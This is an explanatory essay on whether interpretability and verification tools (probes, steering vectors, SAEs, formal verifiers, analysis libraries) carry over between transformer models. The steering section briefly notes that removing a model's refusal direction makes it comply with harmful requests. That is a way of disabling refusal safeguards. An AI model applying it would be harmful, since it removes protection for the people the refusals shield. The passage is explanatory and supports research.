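# Whether the shared architecture of transformers lets verification tools transfer across models

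## What does it mean for a verification tool to transfer between models?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers choose the network's design, called its architecture, and a training process then adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts its training text well. Because nobody writes the rules the network uses to make its predictions, the weights come without an explanation of how they work. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find that explanation by examining the inside of the network.

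A verification tool transfers between models when work done on one model reduces the work needed on another. Building an interpretability tool takes labour, data and computing time. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually build a tool for one model, often from labelled examples, and then repeat the whole job for the next. Most large language models share a single architecture, the transformer, so some of this work might be reusable. Some kinds of work carry over much more easily than others.

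### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each. This vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part.

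Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads. At a given position, each head computes how much to draw from that position and from each earlier one, passes the vectors found there through a learned matrix, sums them in those proportions, and adds the total to the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number that comes out, multiplies by a second learned matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Leaving out some normalization steps, a layer turns the vector x into x″ as follows:

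x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that, because each part of a transformer adds its output to a shared vector, the score for a candidate next token is a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. A researcher can therefore ask how much any single part contributed.

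Transformers still differ in size and detail. The eleven models in the study by Armstrong and colleagues have between 16 and 80 layers, and their residual stream vectors also differ in length.

### What the tools take in and put out

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of the input from an activation, such as whether a statement is true. It has to be fitted on labelled examples. One method that takes little compute is a difference of means. To get a truthfulness probe, researchers run the model on some true statements and some false ones, record the residual stream at the last token of each, average the two groups separately, and subtract one average from the other to get a vector w. For a new statement with activation x, the score is the dot product x·w, and a threshold halfway between the two groups turns the score into "true" or "false". Armstrong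 and colleagues built a sentiment probe this way from just 50 positive and 50 negative reviews. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels, but gives no evidence that the model uses the information when it produces an answer.

A steering direction is the same kind of vector put to a different use. The researcher changes the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the vector to the activation, replacing x with x + αw. Fitting it takes examples of the behaviour and a search for a strength α that changes the behaviour without degrading the text. The best-known case is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Adding it makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Unlike probe accuracy, these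 results are evidence that the direction causally affects behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry will stand for one recognizable concept. Given an activation z, it computes

h = ReLU((z − b₁)W₁ + b₂)

ẑ = hW₂ + b₁

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the rows of W₂ are the dictionary entries, and h lists how strongly each entry is active. The list h is longer than z, but training keeps most of it at zero by minimizing ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes using many entries. Both matrices and both b vectors have to be learned, from a large sample of the activations of one particular model.

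Attribution methods score how much each input token or internal component contributed to an output, and many of them require no fitting. Some use the gradient of the output score with respect to each token's vector. Others delete a token and measure how the output changes. Activation patching tests an internal component by overwriting its activation with its value from a different input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, inserting an MLP activation from a run on "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in" flips the prediction from Italy to France. Designing suitable pairs of inputs takes considerable effort for each task. Ferrando and colleagues also cite evidence that popular attribution methods disagree with each other.

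Researchers hope to use these tools to find features and circuits. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept; in an SAE, it is one dictionary entry. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example in language models is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, so after "A B ... A" the model predicts B. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it, which marks B as "preceded by A". When A comes up again, a head in a later layer uses that mark to attend to B and raises B's score. The terms "feature" and "circuit" are both fuzzy, as Neel Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

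In software engineering, "verification" can mean a proof that a program has some property on every possible input. The tools above mostly gather evidence about a model's internals, which is weaker than proof, and a probe that sorts every test statement correctly may still fail on the next one. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accordingly speak of "greater assurance" and treat an account of what a component does as a hypothesis that still has to pass tests. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

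### Two arguments about a shared architecture

The hope for transfer rests on an argument from uniformity:

1. Most large language models consist of the same parts, attention and MLP layers joined by a residual stream.
2. Probes, SAEs and attribution methods operate on those parts.
3. So a tool built for one model will work on the next with little extra effort.
4. Ordinary software has no such common parts, and a codebase in several languages needs several analyzers.
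5. So language models are, in this respect, easier to verify than ordinary software.

The closest published argument is in Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. Karpathy describes a typical neural network as built from two operations, matrix multiplication and thresholding at zero, and argues that having so few primitives to implement makes correctness and performance much easier to guarantee than for classical code. This supports premise 1 but does not establish the conclusion, because guaranteeing that the computer multiplies matrices correctly does not guarantee that the answers are true or harmless. Karpathy also grants that when large networks work well, "it's very hard to tell how".

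The counterargument treats the architecture as a container:

1. The architecture fixes which operations a model performs and in what order. The weights determine what those operations compute.
2. Two training runs on one architecture can produce different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places.
3. Probes, steering directions and SAEs are fits to activations, and the activations depend on the weights.
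4. So a shared architecture is not by itself a reason to expect that a tool fitted in one model, or a conclusion reached with it, will hold in another.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the position of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so the first head of layer 3 need not do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Sharkey and colleagues add that architectural parts are poor units of analysis, because single neurons and single heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over more than one layer. Two models can therefore have the same parts but differ in what researchers need to understand about them.

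Both sides accept that transformers share the same parts. They disagree about whether premise 3 of the uniformity argument follows from premise 2, and the answer depends on what counts as the tool.

### Software, procedure, fitted tool, finding

A team that has built a truthfulness probe for one model might reuse its work on a second model at four levels.

Transferring a verification tool might mean reusing the software that runs the model on a statement and copies out the residual stream at a chosen layer. The shared architecture helps directly here, because the second model also has a residual stream and layers. Reuse still takes some work because transformers lack a standard interface. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a wrapper designed to provide one.

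Transferring a verification tool might mean reusing its procedure, which is to collect labelled statements, pick a layer, average the activations for each label, subtract one average from the other, and set a threshold. These steps don't depend on attention or MLPs, so they would run on any network that has activations. Ferrando and colleagues note that steering by vector addition also works on some language models that are not transformers. A shared architecture also doesn't guarantee that the procedure will produce a good probe. Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar procedure to all eleven of their models, using 50 labelled questions to build a "correctness direction" in each and then using that direction to choose among candidate answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the models scored between 29% and 47% unaided and between 66% and 85% with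 the direction. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the same procedure raised the score of the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, from 58% to 93%, but lowered that of the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, from 37% to 34%. The settings may also need to change between models. Armstrong and colleagues took their refusal direction at half depth in ten of the models, but in Qwen2.5-72B it worked only at three quarters depth. In Mistral-7B the direction was weak, and adding it made the model refuse only 20% of harmless prompts.

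Reusing the fitted tool means reusing the vector w itself. If the two residual streams have different lengths, the dot product x·w is undefined. Even if the lengths match, w may not work on the second model. If we apply a rotation O to everything a model adds to its residual stream, and build the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from the stream, we get a second model with the same architecture and the same output on every input, but its residual stream is xO wherever the original's was x. (This works with RMSNorm, the normalization Llama 2 uses, because it depends on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, and on a learned scaling that one can fold into the next matrix.) The correct probe for the second model is wO, since (xO)·(wO) = x·w. The old vector w computes (xO)·w instead, and for a random rotation in thousands of dimensions w and wO are almost at right angles,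 so the score is close to useless. Interpretability researchers say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture does not single out any set of axes as the meaningful ones.

The procedure survives the rotation perfectly well. Run the difference of means again on the twin and it returns exactly wO. The old vector is also salvageable if somebody fits a map between the models, a function, usually linear, that turns one model's activations into the other's on the same inputs. For the twin, that map is O. Real pairs of models differ by more than a rotation, so the quality of a carried tool becomes something to measure. Armstrong and colleagues compare it with the native tool, the one fitted in the second model directly, and report recovery:

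R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

where E is the effect of each tool and E₀ is the result with no tool. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly unaided, 80% with its native direction and 70% with a carried one, recovery is 75%.

Finally, the team might reuse the finding, "this model represents truth linearly". The finding holds in the twin even though the fitted tool fails there, but the twin was built to compute the same thing. For an independently trained model, the finding is only a conjecture, and it combines several conjectures. Trott distinguishes five ways a mechanism might correspond across models: in its function, its position, when it appears in training, its relations to other components, and its geometry. The second model might have a direction that separates true from false statements, but have it at a different depth or acquire it later in training. Sun and Toneva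 instead try to determine whether two models share an interpretation without first writing the interpretation down. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

Of the four levels, the shared architecture directly affects only whether the software transfers. The procedure transfers only if the new network contains what the procedure looks for, the fitted tool only if the two models' activations match or there is a map between them, and the finding only if the two models have learned similar things.

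### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called this universality. The claim about circuits is stronger than the claim about features, since two networks could contain the same features and compute them differently. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a couple of low-level features recurred across models. For instance, neurons that respond to curves appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. These are all convolutional networks, but their architectures differ considerably, and some of the models were trained on a different set of images. So the hypothesis was not originally about the effects of a shared architecture. If anything, the early examples suggest that similar tasks and data matter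 more, though a few edge-like features in vision models are weak evidence for any view about language models.

Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could survive even if universality were false, but that the kind of research that makes sense depends on whether it is true. If the strongest version holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, and years of work on one model would help with all the others. If universality is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. In intermediate cases, some lessons would carry over and others would have to be learned again.

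*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong from weak universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Experiments on small networks favoured the weak version. If it also holds for large models, many procedures and knowledge of what to look for would transfer, but tools fitted to one model and specific findings would need work in each new model. Nanda's glossary describes the boldest form of universality, that a limited family of circuits characterizes how language models learn, as probably false. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, still lists the question as open and reports that some universal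 circuits exist but many are specific to a model or a task.

A commenter in the forum thread *Why I'm not too worried about architecture-dependent mech interp methods* suggests that safety may require only one interpretable model at each level of capability, provided there is a good enough case for using that model over its rivals. Tools could then be less universal, because researchers would not have to understand every system on the market. They would still face the transfer problem whenever a more capable model replaced the one they had studied.

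## Why do programming languages need separate analyzers, and do neural networks escape this?

Static analyzers, programs that look for bugs in other programs without running them, depend on the language of the code they check. The argument from uniformity overstates this dependence. It relies on a contrast with ordinary software, which supposedly needs a separate analyzer for each language.

### One bug in two languages

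A static analyzer parses the source text into a tree that records the structure of each statement. It uses the tree to build a model of the program's control flow (the orders in which statements can run) and data flow (where each value can travel). Then it checks the model against a rule, such as "no path leads from a null value to a use of that value".

Take a function that looks up a user and returns the length of the user's name. In Java it might read:

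```
User u = find(id);
return u.name().length();
```

Suppose `find` returns null, meaning "no object", when the user doesn't exist. In the model, `u` may then be null on the path from the first line to the second. Under Java's rules, calling a method on null throws an exception, so the analyzer reports a possible crash. If the programmer inserts `if (u == null) return 0;` between the two lines, the path splits and `u` cannot be null on the branch that reaches the call, so the warning disappears.

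Here is the same function in Objective-C, a language for Apple devices:

```
User *u = find(id);
return [[u name] length];
```

The analyzer needs a new parser for the square brackets, but the bigger problem is that Objective-C handles null differently. Calling a method on a null object does nothing and returns zero. For a missing user, the function returns 0 and the program continues, so the Java rule would report a crash that cannot happen. Other code may still mistake the 0 for a real length, but finding that bug takes a different rule. The analyzer therefore depends on the language's semantics (what each construct does when it runs) as well as its syntax.

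### What analyzers share across languages

Compiler writers avoided much of the duplication by using an intermediate representation, a simpler language between source code and machine code. Compilers for C, C++, Swift and Rust can all translate programs into the intermediate representation of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. An analyzer that reads this representation can analyze programs written in any of these languages, although the translation discards some of what the programmer wrote.

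Some bug-finding tools have the same design. Infer, which Facebook acquired with the startup Monoidics in 2013, looks for null dereferences and for memory and resource leaks in Java, C and Objective-C. Separate frontends translate the source code into a common intermediate language, and Infer analyzes the translation. For C and its relatives, Infer relies on an existing compiler frontend, Clang, to parse the code. According to Infer's *Releases* page, a related project, Infer#, added C# through a frontend that outputs the common language as a JSON file for Infer to read. The same release gave "preliminary Java support" to Pulse, one of Infer's checkers, although Infer already handled Java. Translating Java into the common language had evidently not been enough to make Pulse work on it.

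CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, turns a program into a database and looks for bugs by running queries on it. According to GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, each language has its own extractor, which produces the data, and its own database schema, which defines what the tables contain and how they relate. For a codebase in several languages, CodeQL builds the databases one language at a time. All of them use the same query language, which GitHub's *About the QL language* describes as a general language for hierarchical data, and every query compiles to the same relational algebra. But a query about method calls in Java refers to tables in the Java schema, so a database with another schema needs its own version of the query.

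Premise 4 of the uniformity argument, that ordinary software has no common parts, is therefore too strong. Without sharing, running 20 checks on 5 languages could require 100 separate analyses. A common intermediate language reduces this to 5 frontends and 20 checks, plus some work to adapt checks to particular languages. Transformers avoid most of the frontend work because their operations already form something like a common intermediate language.

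Neural networks still need analysis rules fitted to each model. A rule about null works on every Java program because the language definition specifies what null is and what happens when a program uses it. No such definition specifies which direction in a transformer's residual stream represents "this statement is false", so researchers have to find that direction in each model before any rule can refer to it.

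### The architecture as a processor

Reverse engineering is a closer comparison than source-code analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the binary file that a computer runs. The architecture corresponds to the processor or virtual machine that runs the program, the activations to the program's memory, and a feature to a variable.

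In this analogy, a shared architecture corresponds to a shared instruction set, the basic operations a chip can carry out. A disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, works on every binary for a given chip. Its output is a long list of steps such as "load this number, add 5, store the result", but the list doesn't show what the number is for. Olah gives the example y = x + 5, which means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. Software that copies activations out of any transformer does roughly the disassembler's job. Someone still has to work out what the activations represent, which Olah expects to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, with no "cookie cutter process" to follow.

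The analogy favours the view that the architecture is only a container, but it may exaggerate the differences between models. Two binaries for the same chip can do unrelated jobs, whereas language models all learn to predict text, often much the same text, and might end up with similar programs. The analogy may also make networks look easier to reverse engineer than they are. Most bytes in a computer's memory represent a single thing, which helps reverse engineers divide memory into variables. Olah suggests that activation functions such as ReLU similarly encourage features to line up with single neurons, but concedes that many neurons don't fit this pattern. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so it lacks even this partial help.

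Olah also raises a problem that any form of verification faces. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can check every input. Researchers can study toy networks with few inputs, consider only inputs close to a chosen one, or try to understand the weights, which are a finite description of everything the network does. Formal verifiers mostly take the second approach.

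### Bounds on two neurons

A formal verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. The usual property is local robustness, which means that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one.

The dominant method is bound propagation. The following example adds ReLUs to one from Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The inputs x₁ and x₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1, and the network has two neurons and one output:

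h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that z never exceeds 2.5. It holds because the maximum of z is 2, but no number of test inputs would prove it.

The version of bound propagation that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and z lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows h₁ and h₂ to reach 2 together, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

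CROWN, a more precise method, keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. For an input y between −2 and 2, ReLU(y) is never more than y/2 + 1, so

z ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel and the bound falls from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5, so the verifier has to answer "unknown".

A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. If both neurons are active, z = 2x₁. If only the first is active, z = x₁ + x₂, and if only the second is, z = x₁ − x₂. If neither is, z = 0. None of these can exceed 2, which proves the property. Two neurons gave four cases, and n neurons can give 2ⁿ. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a complete verifier may take exponential time in the worst case.

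### One verifier for many architectures

The proof needed a rule for each operation that turns bounds on the operation's inputs into bounds on its output, but it did not depend on what the neurons represent. Such rules can be chained in any order. The library auto_LiRPA uses them by treating a network as a graph of operations and deriving bounds for any point in the graph, whether the network is convolutional, a plain stack of MLP layers or a transformer.

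Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition that uses common file formats, ONNX for the networks and VNN-LIB for the properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses auto_LiRPA, entered all 30 sets of problems, which covered networks such as image classifiers, aircraft controllers, database components and models of power grids. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. When other tools could not take a network, it was often because they did not support one of its operations. Bright, for instance, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU.

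A set of problems called ACAS Xu is an example of full reuse. It contains 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and their five outputs represent turn advisories. Each input and output has the same meaning in every network, so the organizers could check four of the ten properties on all 45 networks without rewriting the properties. A verifier still has to run separately on each network. Across the whole set, α,β-CROWN found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

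With formal verifiers, the software and procedure transfer between models without a tool being fitted to each one, and the result is a proof. The uniformity argument therefore describes formal verifiers better than it describes probes or SAEs. But verifiers only need networks to consist of operations for which someone has written rules, even if their architectures differ, much as Infer needs only a frontend for each language.

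The weights still affect whether a verifier succeeds. One set of problems in the competition comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Training matters too. The creators of another set ran α,β-CROWN on two image classifiers with the same architecture and training data, but trained to resist pixel changes of different sizes. Out of 10,000 problems for each classifier, the verifier exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on 1,433 for one and 132 for the other. The test for each network used changes of the size it was trained to resist, so the gap isn't due to the weights alone.

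Building a new verifier may also be getting easier, which would make reusing the software less valuable. Two people wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up, over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Deciding which property to check is a separate task, and for language models it may be the larger one. "The advisory is correct in this situation" can be written as inequalities between five numbers, but nobody knows how to write "the answer is harmless" as inequalities between token scores.

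### How large a network the verifiers can handle

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes to as little as one pixel and as many as all 150,528 input values.

The results for transformers are far more modest. The competition's main transformer problems use two image models with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many. To make the models easier to verify, their designers kept them to two or three layers and replaced the usual layer normalization with a simpler kind. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but this result needs caution because the designers had removed most cases with counterexamples. They warned that the set may not expose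 a verifier that wrongly reports proofs, a warning Ladner and colleagues reproduce. On other problems, the organizers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input, while a convolutional layer multiplies the input by fixed weights. But difficulty doesn't depend on parameter count alone. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 problems on a set of image generators, some containing transformers, with up to 68 million parameters. Only five input numbers vary in those problems, compared with 3,072 in the small transformers.

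The competition also has a language task, safeNLP, which tests whether a classifier still recognizes a sentence after rewording. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of its problems. However, the classifiers have about 4,000 parameters and take a 30-number summary of the sentence as input, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the summary.

Networks are also harder to verify when they are deeper or need more memory. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network across two graphics processors and used plain intervals for some intermediate bounds, the final bounds changed by about 2.5 in a four-layer network and by about 750 in a six-layer one. They calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds.

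The strongest claim for a language model is in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), where Zhang, Huang and colleagues report what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The guarantee covers very small changes to the vectors that represent the input tokens. These changes are typically 0.001 to 0.002 per number, or 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the guarantee doesn't extend to replacing even one word. The bounds across several layers also rely on an error estimate from sampled inputs, multiplied by a safety factor. The paper describes all its certified results as sound, and a search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none, but a sampled estimate isn't a proof. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Based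 on the search for counterexamples, up to 91% could have been certifiable.

### Proofs that depend on understanding the model

Zhang and colleagues also applied their bounds to the inside of the model. Earlier research on GPT-2 small had identified two attention heads in the first layer as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to an earlier copy of the current word. They tested whether each head would keep attending most to the same token under small changes to the input. At a change of 0.0005, they could certify this on all 60 test sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. A failure to certify can also mean that the bounds are too loose, so the second head may be steadier than this result suggests. The method for computing the bounds is general, but someone first had to discover which heads in this particular model were worth testing.

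Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made the proof itself depend on such knowledge. They trained one-layer transformers without MLPs to output the largest number in a short sequence, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible sequence. With four positions and 64 possible numbers in each, this takes 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) runs, and each additional position multiplies the total by 64.

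A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the model works. The attention head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof can therefore bound how strongly the head prefers larger numbers and how reliably the copied number gets the highest score, then combine the two bounds without running every sequence. The result is lower than the true accuracy because each simplification has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

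*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested its proof strategies on 151 transformers, trained from different random starting points on the same small task of finding the largest number in a list. The strategies were reusable to some degree, although each model needed its own calculation from its own weights. The strategies also assumed that the models solved the task in a particular way. If a transformer with the same architecture used a different algorithm, the same calculation would still return a valid lower bound on its accuracy, but the bound could be close to zero.

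## Does the same analysis software work on every transformer?

A researcher can use the same few lines of code to record an activation or add a steering direction in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and most other open transformers. Analysis software works less well on models that replace part of the standard attention or MLP layer. Even when a procedure runs without errors on two models, its results can be much more reliable on one than on the other.

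### One interface for many models

Most open models run on Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) puts the library at about a million lines of code and more than 400 architectures, some of them for images or audio. The maintainers want each model's computation to be readable in a single file, so they repeat code across files. But the files don't always use the same names for the same parts. For example, Dumas notes that the stack of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama.

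The names matter because most interpretability tools rely on hooks. A hook is a function that PyTorch, the framework these models run on, calls whenever a chosen part of the network produces its output. The hook can copy the output or change it before the next part receives it, which is enough for probing, steering and patching, but the researcher has to specify the part by name. Hooks are not specific to transformers, and *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) lists several libraries that work on any PyTorch model.

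TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, used to avoid the naming problem by rewriting every model to fit a single transformer implementation. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls this "a beautiful design in theory", since analysis code written once worked on every supported model. But adding a model took so much work that support lagged behind the field, and any divergence from the Hugging Face version could cause bugs.

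NNsight, another library, wraps the original Hugging Face code, so the model computes exactly what it would without the tool. But models name their parts differently, and researchers have to handle those differences themselves. nnterp, the wrapper by Dumas, is built on NNsight and gives the parts the same names in every model it supports, so `model.layers_output[5]` is always the output of layer 5. nnterp also includes ready-made code for steering and a few other methods.

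Since version 3.0 came out in April 2026, TransformerLens has wrapped the original code too. Each architecture has an adapter, a short file that matches Hugging Face's names to standard ones. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* gives an example for a Llama-style model that matches 16 parts, from the token vectors to the output matrix. The adapter also declares a few facts, such as the kind of normalization. Version 3.0 covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families under version 2.0. According to TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration*, users can add adapters without changing the library. Larson, who maintains the library, is also working on a tool that has Claude draft adapters.

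These coverage figures are hard to compare because there is no agreed way to count kinds of transformer. Dumas reports that nnterp supports more than 50 model variants, but counts 16 architecture families in one place and 21 in another. The appendix lists 26 Hugging Face model classes, four of them for Qwen models.

### When the code underneath changes

Tools that wrap someone else's code can break whenever that code changes. Before version 4.54 of the Hugging Face library, a layer of a Qwen or Llama model returned a tuple, a sequence whose first item was the array of activations. From 4.54 onwards, the layer returned the array itself. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

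Suppose a researcher steers eight prompts at once by adding a direction to `output[0]`, which holds the activations for all eight prompts in the old version but only for the first prompt in the new one. With the new version, the program still runs without an error but steers only the first prompt, so the direction looks much weaker than it is.

nnterp tests every model when it loads it, and it caught this change on the day of the release. The tests check, for example, that outputs have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to 1, and that editing an activation changes the model's output. Dumas describes them as sanity checks and warns that subtler bugs may get through. TransformerLens compares the output of each adapter with that of the original model. This should catch a wrong computation, but it could miss a correct computation in which one part has the wrong label.

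Activations can also change while the model's output stays the same. Older versions of TransformerLens simplified the weights when they loaded a model. GPT-2's normalization, for example, begins by subtracting the average of a vector's entries, so the library subtracted that average in advance from everything the model wrote to the residual stream. This did not affect the predictions, but an activation of (5, 1, 3) would become (2, −2, 0). A probe that answers "true" when the first entry exceeds 4 would then change its answer.

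TransformerLens version 3 keeps a model's original weights unless the user switches on a compatibility mode. Its migration guide lists this as the biggest change in behaviour. A probe fitted before the upgrade can therefore stop working afterwards, even though the model is the same.

### How uniform current transformers are

Text models have largely converged on Llama's design. Hugging Face mapped which models in its library borrow code from which, and Llama is the hub. The GLM model's attention code, for instance, is Llama's with one matrix redefined. TransformerLens's adapter specification describes the common pattern as RMSNorm, rotary position embeddings, a gated MLP, and separate matrices for queries, keys, values and outputs.

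All the models discussed below have a residual stream, so a probe, steering direction or SAE that uses only the stream will run on any of them once someone has fitted it to that model. The differences between the models affect tools that use the internals of the attention and MLP layers.

Attention varies the most. A head computes a query from the current position's vector and a key from the vector at each position it can attend to. How well the query matches each key determines how much of that position's value vector the head copies. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start, so position information is in the residual stream. A researcher can multiply a head's query and key matrices together once and see which tokens the head attends to most strongly. Llama-style models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. How strongly a head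 attends to a token then also depends on how far away the token is, so no single matrix describes the head's attention.

In GPT-2, every head has its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set to save memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. A researcher who overwrites one set to test a single head will change four heads.

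Latent attention, which DeepSeek's models use, compresses each token's vector into a shorter one and computes the keys and values of all heads from that. Many tools are built for models in which a head's key matrix is applied directly to the residual stream. To work with latent attention, they have to handle two matrices in sequence, plus a separate component for position.

Some layers also limit how far back a head can attend. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss alternates between full attention and sliding attention, which covers only a recent stretch of text. In an induction circuit, the later head has to find what followed an earlier copy of the current token. A head in a sliding layer cannot do this if the earlier copy lies outside its window, so a test that uses widely spaced repetitions would miss induction heads in those layers.

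Even where a model computes ordinary attention weights, a tool may not be able to read them. For a text of 10,000 tokens, a single head has about 50 million weights. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention avoid storing them by processing the text in blocks and keeping only running totals. To inspect the weights, a researcher has to switch to a slower implementation that Hugging Face calls "eager". nnterp then locates the weights through a particular variable in Hugging Face's code, which a new release may rename. Dumas lists four model classes, including the one for gpt-oss, for which access to attention weights is still unfinished.

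Differences in normalization can also cause errors. Llama normalizes the vector that each attention or MLP layer reads. Gemma 2 does too, but it also normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the stream. A tool that treats the attention layer's output before this second normalization as its contribution to the stream will get the size of that contribution wrong. The mistake is easy to miss because both models' code uses the name `post_attention_layernorm`, which refers to the normalization just before the MLP in Llama but to the normalization of attention's output in Gemma 2. Gemma models also multiply each token's vector by the square root of the number of entries in the vector. In Gemma-2-9B, whose vectors have 3,584 entries, a tool that reads token vectors straight from the model's table gets values about 60 times too small.

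The MLP itself has changed since GPT-2. In an ordinary MLP, a neuron's activation depends on a single direction a. In a gated MLP, it is the product of two terms:

ordinary neuron: f(x·a)

gated neuron: f(x·g) × (x·u)

where f is the nonlinear function. Researchers often describe a neuron by the direction that activates it and the direction it writes to the stream. A gated neuron has two input directions, g and u. When x·u changes sign, the neuron's contribution to the stream reverses, so "this neuron promotes the word Paris" may be true on one input and the opposite of the truth on another.

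A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs, called experts, in each layer, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Analysis software therefore can't assume that every token passes through the same MLP weights. If a researcher overwrites an activation, the router may choose different experts later in the model, and the original and modified runs can then use different weights. Gradient-based methods tend to miss such a switch because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. nnterp can load several mixture-of-experts models but does not yet give access to the router's scores.

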